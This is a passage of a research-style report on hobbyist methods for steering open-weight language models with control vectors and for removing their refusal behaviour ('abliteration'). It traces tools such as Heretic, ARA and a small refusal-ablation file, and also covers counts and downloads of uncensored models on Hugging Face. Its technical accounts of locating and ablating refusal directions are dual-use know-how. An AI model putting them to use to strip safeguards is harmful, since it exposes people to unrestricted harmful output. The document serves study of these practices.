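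The most developed collections came from jukofyork, who wanted better fiction. Around June 2024, jukofyork offered vectors for seven models in *creative-writing-control-vectors-BETA-v0.1*. They included Command R and Qwen2, the two models named in the June fix, so hobbyist use probably exposed the gap. Later versions let a writer move between plain and ornate language, or between narration and dialogue, and adjust characters' darker personality traits. Some vectors had a narrow purpose. For the experimental set in *creative-writing-control-vectors-v2.5.1-EXPERIMENTAL*, jukofyork used prompts requesting a storyteller who never writes that a character "steeled" themselves.

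Combining vectors was harder than using one, because the directions overlap and their effects can pile up. In *Great work!*, jukofyork suggested a correction to another hobbyist. If $\mathbf{s}$ is the sum of all the scaled vectors, the program adds it to the activation and then shrinks or stretches the result to the activation's original length:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{s}\rVert}\,(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{s}).$$

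For example, if the activation is (3, 4), with a length of 5, and the vectors add up to (5, 2), the sum is (8, 6), with a length of 10. The program halves this to (4, 3), so the activation turns towards the wanted style but keeps its original length. jukofyork expected this to prevent much of the gibberish that appears when vectors are applied too strongly. The other hobbyist adopted the idea and reported that it seemed to work, but had not compared the results.

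### Sliders and restarts

llama.cpp's *Feature Request* (2024) contains the best account of everyday use. Its author, a creative writer of some sort, used control vectors to steer a model's replies and had built a small web page with a slider for each one. The trouble was that llama.cpp's server read the vectors only when it started. Every time the writer moved a slider or switched a vector off, the server had to restart and load the whole model again.

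The request, dated 6 December 2024, was for a way to change control vectors while the server was running. llama.cpp already allowed this for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model. The requester thought the change would make control vectors useful to many other people. A 2026 copy of the page shows the request still open, with two comments, four reactions and nobody assigned. By then, more than 110,000 GitHub users had starred the project, which is much like bookmarking it.

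So at least one person cared enough about control vectors to write a server and an interface for them. Few others seem to have been annoyed enough by the restarts to add their support, so probably few were adjusting vectors this way. The low support can't be used to estimate how many people used a fixed vector, since they never needed to restart anything.

### How many people used them

The code history shows when people could use control vectors, but very little about how many did. By December 2024, repeng had 493 stars and 40 forks (copies that other users make to modify the code) and had last been updated in September, according to the same record in which vgel describes the library. On Hugging Face, jukofyork's experimental collection had 60 downloads in a month in late 2024. schnapper79's set, in *control_vectors*, had 90 downloads in a month and no likes.

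PromptLayer's *creative-writing-control-vectors-v3.0*, an entry in a software vendor's catalogue, gives a far larger figure of 246,637 downloads for jukofyork's third version, with no date or source. The collection covers models from 7 to 123 billion parameters, with several files for each, so if the count includes every file, a modest number of people or a few automated scripts could account for much of it. The figure might also be right, and version 3.0 might have been much more popular than related releases. Without a first-hand count from Hugging Face, there is no good way to choose between these explanations.

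Download counts can also understate use, because they miss vectors that people make at home and never upload. Leino and Karlgren (2025) write in *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors* that control vectors "have recently gained popularity", but they mean as a method of steering language models, and they give no count of hobbyists.

Support in other inference engines was patchy. ExLlamaV2, an engine for consumer graphics cards, has no built-in support for control vectors. A hobbyist wrote an add-on, *Creative Writing Control Vectors Integration for ExLlamaV2*, that loads jukofyork's files, and described it as a proof of concept that might not match llama.cpp's behaviour. Hugging Face's transformers library allows intervention between layers, which is how repeng works, but using it this way requires writing Python code. A program built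 on llama.cpp offers control vectors only if its developers expose the setting.

The evidence fits a hobby of hundreds of people better than one of many tens of thousands. The hobbyists were mostly writers and tinkerers who didn't mind using a command line. This is a guess from a handful of numbers, and one reliable download count for version 3.0 could overturn it.

### Refusal removal in a 478-kilobyte file

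The shared collections mainly contained vectors for mood and style. From the start, llama.cpp had let users steer a model away from refusal by giving a vector a negative strength, but Arditi and colleagues had found that subtracting the refusal direction damages ordinary text more than ablating it. Hobbyists who wanted to remove refusals therefore edited the weights and uploaded the whole model.

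In August 2026 the security researcher Matt Suiche combined the two techniques in *Autoresearch*, releasing a refusal direction for DeepSeek V4 Flash as a 478-kilobyte control-vector file. The file was meant for ablating the direction while the model runs. A complete edited copy of the same model took up 166.9 gigabytes, roughly 350,000 times as much.

The file is so small because it contains one direction for each steered layer and nothing else. Suiche made a similar file for Qwen3.8-27B, in which the directions have 5,120 numbers each and cover 63 layers. At 4 bytes per number, that comes to

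$$63 \times 5{,}120 \times 4 \approx 1.29 \text{ million bytes},$$

or 1.3 megabytes. Two complete edited copies of that model took up 20.6 and 30.9 gigabytes.

Suiche also compared a full weight edit of the Qwen model with ablation at run time. The model answered 81.2% of the test requests with either method, as expected from the algebra for a model of this design. This is good evidence that the small file can replace the large one, at least on that model.

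The figure is much weaker evidence of the answers' quality. Many of Suiche's tests concerned computer security, where answers can be checked by compiling and running the code, and his post at first implied that his scoring included such checks. He later added a correction saying that the scoring depended only on the surface of the text. When he falsified every number and version in 1,210 answers that the scorer had counted as successes, it still counted all of them as successes.

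Ordinary llama.cpp can't use these files properly. Its vector format has no field for the operation, because the program has only ever supported addition. Suiche added a label that marks a vector for ablation, but an unmodified copy of llama.cpp ignores the label and adds the direction. The direction runs from answering towards refusing, so adding it pushes the model towards refusing, and the program gives no warning. Suiche therefore published modified versions of llama.cpp and of vLLM, an engine used mostly on servers. The vLLM change took 272 lines.

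For the Qwen model he also released the edit as an 8.6-megabyte LoRA adapter, which works with Hugging Face's standard adapter library and needs no modified software. He had not tried loading it in llama.cpp or vLLM. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, an adapter confined to the attention layers did far worse than the vector, because most of the behaviour lay in the thousands of expert matrices that the adapter didn't change.

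Hobbyists usually want a model at several levels of quantisation, and one contributor's 25 versions of Qwen3.8-27B came to 423.7 gigabytes. Editing them all in the usual way would mean uploading about as much again. Suiche calculates that his one small adapter file would serve the whole set. At 4 bits the weights are off by 12%, but the error in the edit is only 3.57%, because most of the rounding noise lies in other directions. He had not tested how the quantised models behave with the adapter. The file fits only one release of one model, since another model's directions and weights are different.

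Anyone counting edited models would see one small upload where there might have been 25 large ones. A host that takes down full edited models would have to recognise a file that contains no model and is small enough to email.

The saving mainly benefits the distributor, though. Someone using the vector still has to download the original model, have a machine that can run it and install the altered engine. Someone who downloads a complete edited copy needs an equally capable machine but no special software, so the 166.9-gigabyte file was probably still easier for a newcomer to use in 2026.

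## The software record of refusal removal, from research post to automatic tool

Refusal removal went from a forum post to a downloadable model in four days, whereas control vectors took five and a half months to get from a research paper into llama.cpp. Hobbyists already had programs that could load a model with edited weights.

### From a forum post to a new word

Arditi and colleagues posted their preview on 27 April 2024, with a link to a notebook of runnable code. On 1 May the Hugging Face user hjhj3168 opened a repository for an edited version of Llama 3 8B, compressed to 6 bits per weight for home use. This seems to be the earliest hobbyist edit on record. hjhj3168 called the model "orthogonalized", after the mathematical term for making the weights' output perpendicular to a direction.

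On 7 May, ten days after the forum post, another user, failspy, uploaded an "abliterated" version of the same model. In the notes to a later version, failspy explained that the word was a pun on "ablate" and "obliterated", meant to distinguish these models from fine-tuned "uncensored" ones. failspy thought ablation was more precise than fine-tuning, needed much less data and kept more of the original model's knowledge. But failspy also warned that the model might still refuse, misunderstand a request or lecture the user about ethics, and asked people to report any quirks. failspy thought the newest version hallucinated less than earlier ones, but gave no measurements.

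failspy didn't see the method as being only about refusal. Someone could compare a model's activations with and without a particular system prompt, for example, and build the resulting behaviour into the weights. failspy later made a model with a melancholic style this way.

### Labonne's tutorial

Maxime Labonne published a step-by-step guide, *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, on Hugging Face on 13 June 2024, four days before Arditi and colleagues' full paper came out.

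Labonne had simplified failspy's notebook, which failspy had adapted from the researchers' own. The code relied on TransformerLens, a library for recording and altering a model's activations. Labonne thanked two people for creating and maintaining the library, including Neel Nanda, a co-author of the refusal paper. At this stage, hobbyists were using the researchers' tools almost unchanged.

The procedure still took some manual work. TransformerLens could load only models it supported, so Labonne had to give the model the name of a supported one. The code computed candidate directions from different layers. For each of the top 20, it printed the model's answers to four test requests with that direction removed. It filtered out answers that contained stock refusal phrases, but a person had to read the rest and choose a layer. Arditi and colleagues had used numerical scores for this choice.

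The edited model stopped refusing, but its scores fell on every benchmark Labonne ran. Although the guide was about removing refusals "without retraining", Labonne then trained the model further on examples of better and worse answers to repair it. This took 6 hours and 45 minutes on six workstation graphics cards and recovered most of the loss, except on a test of school mathematics. Labonne had started from a blend of several fine-tuned models, which may have been more fragile than the official releases that the researchers edited with little loss.

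### Attempts to do less damage

Over the next year or so, hobbyists looked for edits that wouldn't leave the model needing repair. Labonne tried ablating some layers more strongly than others. *Projected Abliteration*, an article posted on Hugging Face on 25 October 2025, proposed changing the direction being ablated.

In Gemma 3 12B, the article's author found that the usual difference between the harmful and harmless averages, $\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_H - \boldsymbol{\mu}_A$, pointed partly away from the harmless average. Ablating it therefore also disturbs the model's handling of ordinary requests. The proposed remedy is to take out the part that lies along the harmless average before ablating anything:

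$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{proj}} = \mathbf{r} - (\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}_A^\top\mathbf{r})\,\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}_A,$$

where $\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}_A$ is the harmless average scaled to length one. Suppose the harmless average is (5, 0) and the harmful one is (3, 4). Their difference is (−2, 4), and ablating that direction moves the harmless average to (4, 2). The projected direction is (0, 4). Ablating it moves the harmful average to (3, 0) and leaves the harmless average at (5, 0), so the typical harmless request goes through unchanged.

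The author reported that the edited Gemma model answered harmful test prompts, often with disclaimers that showed it could still detect the harm. Without benchmark scores, the article couldn't show that the change reduced the damage. Gemma 3's activations also contain a few extremely large values, which made the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts look almost alike. Ordinary abliteration left the model writing ungrammatical text until the author clipped these values.

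One reader, who was building an automatic "abliteration engine", called the clipping brilliant and planned to copy it. The reader had also tested the projection and found that it made the engine's scores slightly worse. The reader doubted the theory behind the projection too. Models are trained to comply with harmless requests and refuse harmful ones, so the reader saw no obvious reason for a model to represent refusing and not complying as different things. The author replied "if it ain't broke, don't fix it", arguing that the model's behaviour on harmless requests should be left alone because training had already tuned it.

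Another refinement restores each row of the edited weight matrix to its original length, because ablation changes the row lengths and so the scale of the matrix's output. Young notes that this step and the projection are documented mainly in blog posts. Both are now part of the standard direction-based method in Heretic, a tool that works much like the reader's engine.

### What Heretic automated

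Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, known online as p-e-w, released Heretic on GitHub in late 2025. The exact day is unclear, but *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), a study of edited models on Hugging Face, found none made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November.

A person abliterating a model by hand has to decide which direction to remove, from which layers, and how strongly. The last choice adds a multiplier $w_l$ for each layer to the weight edit:

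$$W_l' = W_l - w_l\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W_l).$$

Setting $w_l = 1$ removes the whole component along the direction, 0.5 removes half, and 0 leaves it unchanged. According to p-e-w's documentation for *Heretic*, the program sets these strengths separately for the attention and feed-forward parts because edits to the feed-forward part tend to do more damage. It can also blend the directions from two neighbouring layers, which often works better than using either one alone.

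Heretic makes these choices by trial and error. It edits the model, counts how many harmful test prompts the edited version refuses, and measures how much its output on harmless prompts differs from the original's. A standard optimisation method then selects new settings similar to the more successful earlier ones, and the process repeats. Usually no version is best on both measures, so the search produces a range of compromises between fewer refusals and less change.

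The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the original model gives token $t$ a probability of $P(t)$ as the first token of its answer, and the edited model gives it $Q(t)$, then

$$D = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

averaged over the harmless prompts. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the original is evenly split between two first tokens and the edit shifts the odds to 60–40, the divergence is 0.02. A shift to 76–24 gives 0.16, and one to 97–3 gives a little over 1.

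p-e-w compared three edits of Gemma 3 12B, which originally refused 97 of 100 harmful prompts. Heretic's version and two made by experienced hobbyists each refused 3. Heretic's had a divergence of 0.16, against 0.45 and 1.04 for the others, and needed no human decisions. But this was one model, tested by the tool's own developer on the same two quantities that the tool is built to minimise. The search also recognises refusals by stock phrases in the first part of an answer. Young cites an informal comparison by a Heretic contributor in which phrase matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts and a language model acting as judge found more than 33. A divergence measured on the first token can also miss damage later in the answer.

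Heretic's search replaced decisions that had required experience. According to p-e-w, anyone who can run a command-line program can use it. In early 2026 it worked on most models with standard architectures, but not on some newer hybrid ones.

### Cost and skill

The computing needed to remove refusals was cheap from the start, at under $5 by Arditi and colleagues' estimate, so the bigger change since 2024 has been in the skill required.

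According to 10a Labs, removing refusals took a working knowledge of transformer internals until November 2025, when Heretic reduced it to one command. This account probably exaggerates how hard it was before. Someone comfortable with Python could have followed Labonne's notebook without much theory, and choosing a layer by reading the model's answers takes more patience than expertise. Knowing the internals mattered when something went wrong, as with Gemma 3's outliers.

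On 25 May 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that it had used Heretic to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes "without any specialist hardware". The edited model answered questions that the original had refused. The newspaper tested altered models with Alice, an AI safety group, and the Irish Times republished the article as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the *Financial Times* that such edits might once have taken "a more informed and persistent actor" but were now much easier for the average person. Weidmann said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

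The ten-minute figure is hard to interpret. According to p-e-w, Heretic takes about 45 minutes to process the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The Llama 3.3 that Meta offers for download has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each or 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The article doesn't specify the model's size or the machine. The journalists may have rented a server, shortened the search or used a smaller version. Their test is decent evidence that people outside AI research can now make the edit quickly, but it doesn't show what hardware they need.

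| Date | Edit | Reported cost or time | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Arditi and colleagues, 70-billion-parameter model | under $5 of computing | research experience with model internals |
| June 2024 | Labonne, 8-billion-parameter model | no figure for the edit; about 40 processor-hours for the repair | Python, and judging answers by eye |
| before November 2025 | usual practice, according to 10a Labs | no figure | working knowledge of transformer internals |
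| early 2026 | p-e-w, Llama 3.1 8B with Heretic | about 45 minutes on one gaming card | running a command-line program |
| May 2026 | *Financial Times*, Llama 3.3 with Heretic | under 10 minutes, machine not given | using a downloaded tool |

At its rated 350 watts, the gaming card would use about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour in 45 minutes, which costs a few cents. That excludes the price of the card, and the $5 figure assumes that someone can rent a far more powerful machine by the hour.

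These figures cover only the edit, which one person has to make once. Everyone who uses the edited model still has to run it, and the edit doesn't make it smaller. Compressed copies of failspy's 8-billion-parameter model needed between 7.7 and 10.1 gigabytes of graphics memory for short conversations, which many gaming cards have. A 70-billion-parameter model needs more memory than most home machines have, even at 4 bits, and the largest open-weight models need a server. This may partly explain why 41% of the edited models and copies in 10a Labs' study have between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

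Editing a large model at home is also harder than the low price suggests, because Heretic has to run the model repeatedly to test each version. Heretic can load the model in quantised form to save memory, but the user still needs a machine with enough memory to hold it.

### An edit without a refusal direction

Heretic 2.0 uses Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) by default and looks for a refusal direction only if the user asks for one. The default changed sometime between early 2026, when the tool's documentation still described directional ablation, and November 2026, when Young tested version 2.0.

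ARA works on each chosen weight matrix separately. It records the matrix's outputs to the residual stream for harmful and harmless prompts, then uses numerical optimisation to find a correction that moves the outputs for harmful prompts towards those for harmless prompts, while keeping the latter unchanged. In Young's tests, the correction has rank 50, compared with rank one for removing a single direction, so it can shift outputs in different directions for different prompts.

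ARA's developer introduced it because they considered directional ablation "woefully inadequate" on the latest models. Young edited an older and a newer release from several model families and found partial support for this claim. ARA lost less of its effectiveness than the direction-based methods did on the newer Gemma and OLMo models, but more on the newer Qwen models. Each comparison used a single ARA run, so more runs could change the results.

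The 2024 edit can fairly be called applied interpretability. Arditi and colleagues made a claim about how models represent refusal, and the edit worked because that claim was at least roughly right. The first version of Heretic still based the form of the edit on that claim but used a search to choose the details. ARA doesn't assume any particular representation. In principle, it can suppress any refusal mechanism that passes through the outputs of the edited matrices, as long as a limited-rank correction is enough.

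ARA is closer to a narrow kind of fine-tuning, in which the model's own activations on harmless prompts replace sample answers. It still draws on the research by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts and by using the knowledge of which matrices write to the residual stream. But unlike the success of early abliteration, ARA's success is not evidence that refusal lies along a direction. The term "applied interpretability" therefore fits early abliteration well but describes Heretic's current default method only loosely.

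### Hobbyist methods in academic papers

Researchers have since used the hobbyists' work. Young's study uses Heretic for all its edits, cites hobbyist blog posts for the projection and the restored row lengths, and treats reports from the tool's contributors as unreviewed evidence. Its searches use prompts that Labonne had repackaged for the 2024 tutorial. Another group used Heretic as the baseline for its own new method, and other researchers have tested defences against Heretic's edits.

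Some ideas have moved back and forth between research and software. In an academic paper, Piras and colleagues proposed removing several related refusal directions. A contributor then wrote a trial version of this method for Heretic, and Young adapted that version and compared it with the tool's other methods.

Heretic also has optional functions for studying models, which plot activations layer by layer or measure the angles between average activations. p-e-w's documentation includes a sample table for a very small Gemma 3 model. In every layer listed, the averages for harmful and harmless prompts have a cosine similarity of at least 0.918, so the refusal direction is a fairly small difference between two vectors that point almost the same way. This helps explain why outliers can spoil the estimate of that direction.

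Young also checked the phrase counts that guide Heretic's search. A separate language model judged the edited models' answers to 972 harmful prompts not used in that search. On average, phrase matching on answers of Heretic's usual length counted about as many refusals as the judge did. But for individual models, the two counts differed by an average of 7 percentage points, more than the 3% refusal rate that p-e-w reported for Heretic's version of Gemma.

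## Counts of edited models, their makers and their downloads

Most hobbyists who remove refusals from a model upload the result to Hugging Face, where researchers can count it. Their counts range from about 6,000 models to more than 12,000, and later counts aren't always higher. The totals differ mainly because researchers chose to count different things.

### How the researchers counted

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that the site had 700,000 language models in June 2024. They estimated that installing each one would take at least ten minutes, or more than 13 years in total, so they worked from model cards instead of testing every model. A model card is the uploader's description page, and it often names the parent model and the training data. Even a card that doesn't mention refusals may name an uncensored parent or a dataset of toxic text.

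Lin and colleagues mapped these relationships as a graph, with arrows from each model or dataset to anything derived from it. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored, 1,218 as censored and 171 datasets as one or the other, then trained a neural network to classify the rest from their descriptions and their neighbours in the graph. The network was right about 99% of the time on labelled models it hadn't seen in training, compared with 74% for keyword matching.

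The network classed 11,598 models as uncensored. Lin and colleagues gave it only 17,104 candidates, although they present the 11,598 as found among the site's 700,000 models. They found 15,732 of the candidates by searching the site for terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW", so an edited model whose name didn't hint at the editing could easily have been left out of the graph. The 99% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the labels came mainly from descriptions by uploaders and a directory website, not from how the models behaved. The team did test 84 of the models classed as uncensored with harmful prompts, and judged all 84 to be uncensored.

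*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) used a script to search names, tags and model cards for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered", "jailbreak" and the stem "abliterat", then filtered out models that don't generate text. On 9 September 2025 this left 8,608 repositories, each a single upload page with its files. The search words also included "roleplay", so the count may include some fiction-writing models whose makers never changed their refusals. Sokhansanj tested 20 models and did not check the rest.

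10a Labs collected 17,727 candidates published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected about 30% as false hits. Of the 12,360 that remained, 3,471 were original uncensored models, 8,164 were compressed copies, 547 were merges (blends of several models) and 178 were datasets. GPT-5 made a single pass and nobody checked a sample by hand, so we don't know how many candidates it wrongly kept or rejected.

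Journalists have published rougher figures. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. NPR didn't explain how it got the number, which may be the count of results from the site's search box. In July 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic".

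| Count | Models up to | What went into it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | text models without safeguards, from 2022 on, copies included | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | repositories matching a keyword, copies included | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | deliberately uncensored models from 2024 on, copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| NPR | May 2026 | abliterated models, method not given | over 6,000 |
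| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | models with one of three tags | over 6,500 |

### Originals, copies and models that never refused

Copies make up most of the larger totals. After someone publishes an edited model at full size, other people quantise it and upload the smaller versions under their own names. Lin and colleagues classed 8,647 of the models they counted, or 75%, as compressed. The share in 10a Labs' count was 66%. Sokhansanj didn't separate originals from copies, but 4,609 of the 8,608 repositories in that count contain GGUF files, the usual format for copies.

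Without these, the three studies' counts are much closer. Lin and colleagues' count falls to 2,951 models, Sokhansanj's to 3,999, and 10a Labs' to 4,018 originals and merges. The match is partly luck, since the periods differ and Sokhansanj's remainder still includes copies in other formats. But three quite different methods gave counts of full-size uncensored models in the low thousands, which seems a much safer estimate than any of the totals.

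The 3,471 originals may not all be different models, because 10a Labs counted repositories rather than unique sets of weights. If a producer uploads a model and then a corrected version in a separate repository, both are counted. Two people who separately run Heretic on the same Qwen model also add two to the count, though their edited models may behave almost identically.

The definitions differ as well. Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whether or not it ever had them. Their earliest entries date from March 2022 and include GPT-J, a plain text predictor from before developers routinely trained open models to refuse, so there was nothing to remove. 10a Labs counted a model as an original only if someone had deliberately removed its safety behaviour, and left out everything published before 2024. These narrower criteria help explain why its total, eight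 months later, is barely higher than Lin and colleagues', although hobbyists had been uploading new models faster than ever since Heretic came out.

Abliteration is harder to count than uncensoring in general. Lin and colleagues found 548 abliterated models in July 2025, fewer than NPR's figure for 2024. They seem to have classified each model by the last step in making it, so a quantised copy of an abliterated model was counted under compression. NPR's figure probably includes such copies. NPR also reports that NCITE, a counterterrorism consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, found more abliterated models on Hugging Face than models uncensored by other means. In the July 2025 data, models trained or fine-tuned on uncensored data outnumbered abliterated ones by three to one. Both findings could be right, because Heretic was released between the two counts. The question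 can't be settled from the records, because 10a Labs found that the descriptions of 21% of the original models gave no sign of the technique used.

All of these totals are small compared with those for Hugging Face as a whole. The 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj counted were about 0.4% of the models on the site at the time.

### Producers and repackagers

10a Labs divided the people behind these models into producers, who remove the refusals, and repackagers, who compress the producers' models. It found at least 1,055 producer accounts and 1,011 repackager accounts. Only 24% of producers also repackaged models.

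Most producers (61%) had published only one uncensored model, which suggests that many tried a tool once and stopped. But 22 accounts made 31% of the originals, an average of about 49 each. One of them used Heretic to edit 72 different base models in 79 days.

The repackagers do the work that makes a model usable at home, because many laptops can't run it at full size. The work needs no knowledge of refusals and is easy to automate, and a few accounts do most of it:

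| Repackager | Copies | Share of all copies |
|---|---|---|
| mradermacher, which calls itself a team and takes requests | 2,905 | 36% |
| an account that chose models by uncensoring keywords | 936 | 11% |
| a student with more than 26,000 models of all kinds | 364 | 4% |
| a community that converts models for Apple computers | 218 | 3% |
| a three-person automated conversion service | 127 | 2% |

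The top three accounts made 52% of all copies, though they may be only two operations, since the student claims to be on the mradermacher team. Several of these accounts convert models of all kinds, and uncensored models are a small part of their output. But about 80% of mradermacher's output is uncensored, by 10a Labs' count. Users had opened about 3,000 discussions on its request page, so at least some of the copying seems to be in response to demand for particular models.

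10a Labs saw no sign that producers and repackagers coordinate. They don't need to, because the originals are public and repackagers can download them with a script. The same groups also handle companies' models. When a commercial AI service paid a well-known producer for its own uncensored model, hobbyist accounts made 73 copies of it.

10a Labs reported an average of 2.4 copies per original (8,164 copies and 3,471 originals). One producer raises this figure, with about 1,800 copies of its 192 originals, or more than nine each. Without that producer's models, the average falls to 1.9, and many originals probably have no copies. The average is also accurate only if every copy's original is in the dataset, which can't be quite true if repackagers were still compressing models from 2023.

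The 2.4 figure still supports 10a Labs' main point that deleting the original doesn't make a model unavailable once others have copied it. Lin and colleagues also found that a third of the uncensored models they studied had spread from Hugging Face to other platforms. But copies can disappear too. After 10a Labs had collected their data, the second-largest repackager's profile and models, including 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face. Some of those models surely survive elsewhere in another format, but nobody has published a check of how many.

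### Which models people edit

Hobbyists seem to edit mostly models they can run themselves. Of 10a Labs' entries, 41% have 3 to 8 billion parameters. In Sokhansanj's data, the most common size by far is 8.1 billion parameters, with about 1,750 repositories, and the most common storage size is 15.8 gigabytes, which just fits on a mid-range gaming card. The thousands of uncensored models in such counts are therefore mainly small ones, which know less and reason worse than the best open-weight models. The larger exceptions matter more than their number suggests. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker found uploads advertised as unrestricted versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1, two recent Chinese models far too large to run on a gaming card.

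According to 10a Labs, the share of new uncensored repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since moved between 43% and 51%. These figures include copies and merges, so a prolific repackager can shift them without anyone editing a new model. Over the whole period, 57% of the repositories derive from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. Alibaba's Qwen family makes up four fifths of the Chinese group, and Meta's Llama makes up about half of the Western group.

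Sokhansanj found the same shift using a different method. Qwen's share of uncensored repositories rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, and the share of Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%.

10a Labs thought hobbyists were more likely to be editing whatever models were popular than choosing Chinese ones because they are easier to uncensor. The choices of individual producers support this. The producer with the 192 originals took 61% of its base models from Chinese families, while two other leading producers took 83% and 69% of theirs from Western families. Downloads of open models in general also shifted toward Chinese developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's internal download records, attributes 6.3% of all downloads since 2020 to Chinese developers, but 17.1% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. The American share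 was 27.5% of all downloads and 15.8% for the newer models.

The share of Microsoft's Phi models in Sokhansanj's data fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, although Microsoft kept releasing them. Sokhansanj suggests that their safety training is harder to remove. It is also possible that hobbyists didn't want them, and upload counts can't show which explanation is right.

### What Hugging Face records as a download

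Upload counts measure makers' effort. Researchers measure use by download counts, which are a poor measure of how many people have a model.

Hugging Face counts a download when a program requests one of certain files from its server, usually a small one that describes the model's configuration. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, requests for details about the file count as well as requests for the file itself, so a program checking whether its stored copy is up to date can add to the total. For GGUF models every file counts, so copying a whole repository with twelve levels of quantisation adds twelve downloads, though Hugging Face says most people take a single file. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that the figures provided to publishers can count the same user more than once.

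Much of the download traffic is automated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of the vLLM engine, whose developers test each change automatically. These tests repeatedly download OPT-125M, a tiny, outdated model that hardly anyone uses. The study used internal records that count at most one download per user, model and day. Even these counts were implausibly high for models from before 2023, so the main analysis excludes downloads of models more than a year old. Lin and colleagues and Sokhansanj had only the public figures, which include neither correction.

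Hugging Face's public all-time download counts can fall. In June 2026, a user who stored them daily reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that the count for one Qwen model had dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. The count for DeepSeek V4 Pro fell 10% over the same days. Hugging Face's staff replied that they knew of the issue and were working on it.

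Download counts can also understate use. A company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and a hobbyist can pass a file to friends. Ollama's registry and other sites count their downloads separately. Sokhansanj also couldn't get figures for 837 of the 8,608 repositories.

These numbers are probably most useful for comparison, since the same faults affect every model's count to some degree. The uncensored model repositories in Sokhansanj's catalogue had 43.1 million downloads in total, about as many as the 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single popular, unedited model of the kind people run at home.

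Within the catalogue, five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads and twenty received 85.8%. (The paper's abstract credits "the top 5%" of accounts with over 60%. That looks like a slip for the top five, because twenty accounts are only 1.5% of the 1,303 and already have far more than 60%. 10a Labs repeated the slip and turned downloads into models.)

It is unclear whether people mostly download the compressed (quantised) copies. Sokhansanj reports that quantised models make up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, or about 4.4 million. The same paper also reports 9.2 million downloads for mradermacher alone, which specialises in quantised copies. These two figures are very unlikely to both be right. Sokhansanj took the level of quantisation from tags and names and treated models without such labels as full precision, which may have put many copies in the wrong group.

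### An average of 15,461

Lin and colleagues report that the 11,598 uncensored models on their list had been downloaded an average of 15,461 times each, which comes to about 179 million downloads. The most downloaded, Mistral-7B-v0.1, accounts for 19,975,745 of them, or 11%, and the top ten account for 47%.

They also report that 25 models had more than a million downloads each. The 15 models ranked just below the top ten therefore had more than 15 million downloads in total, which limits how high the average for the remaining models can be.

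| Models included | Average downloads |
|---|---|
| all 11,598 | 15,461 |
| all but the first | 13,740 |
| all but the first 10 | 8,134 |
| all but the first 25 | at most 6,850 |

Only 7.91% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, so at least 92% had fewer than the average. In Sokhansanj's narrower list, the repositories with known download counts have a mean of about 5,500.

None of the ten most downloaded models is abliterated, so they are also the wrong models for judging demand for refusal removal. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a general-purpose base model that Mistral AI published without safety training, and developers of every kind have built on it. Lin and colleagues count it because it has no safeguards, which is fair under their definition, but its 20 million downloads are almost no evidence of demand for uncensored models. Two more of the top ten are Mistral's chat models. Another four,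 with 30 million downloads between them, are the GPT-Neo and GPT-J text predictors, which are old enough for automated traffic to be a serious concern.

The blog post *what does abliteration actually cost* looks at an edited 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of the most downloaded from a leading producer of abliterated models. The model had about 216,000 downloads, roughly a ninetieth of Mistral-7B-v0.1's figure. That is still a lot for a hobbyist's upload and suggests real interest, but the count comes from the same public counter.

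None of these studies estimates how many people downloaded the models. Orr (2026) wrote in the headline of *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, an April post for the security company Alice, that "millions" download dangerous models. The body of the post mentions only millions of downloads and doesn't explain how they were counted. Downloads can far outnumber people, since a hundred developers whose test servers each fetched a new copy every hour would produce 876,000 downloads in a year.

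## Tests of what edited models will answer

Uploaders usually apply the label "uncensored" themselves, and it may not have been checked. An edited model can still refuse requests, and one that no longer refuses can still give useless answers. Researchers test for both problems by sending harmful requests to edited and unedited models and grading the answers.

### Twenty edited models and five originals

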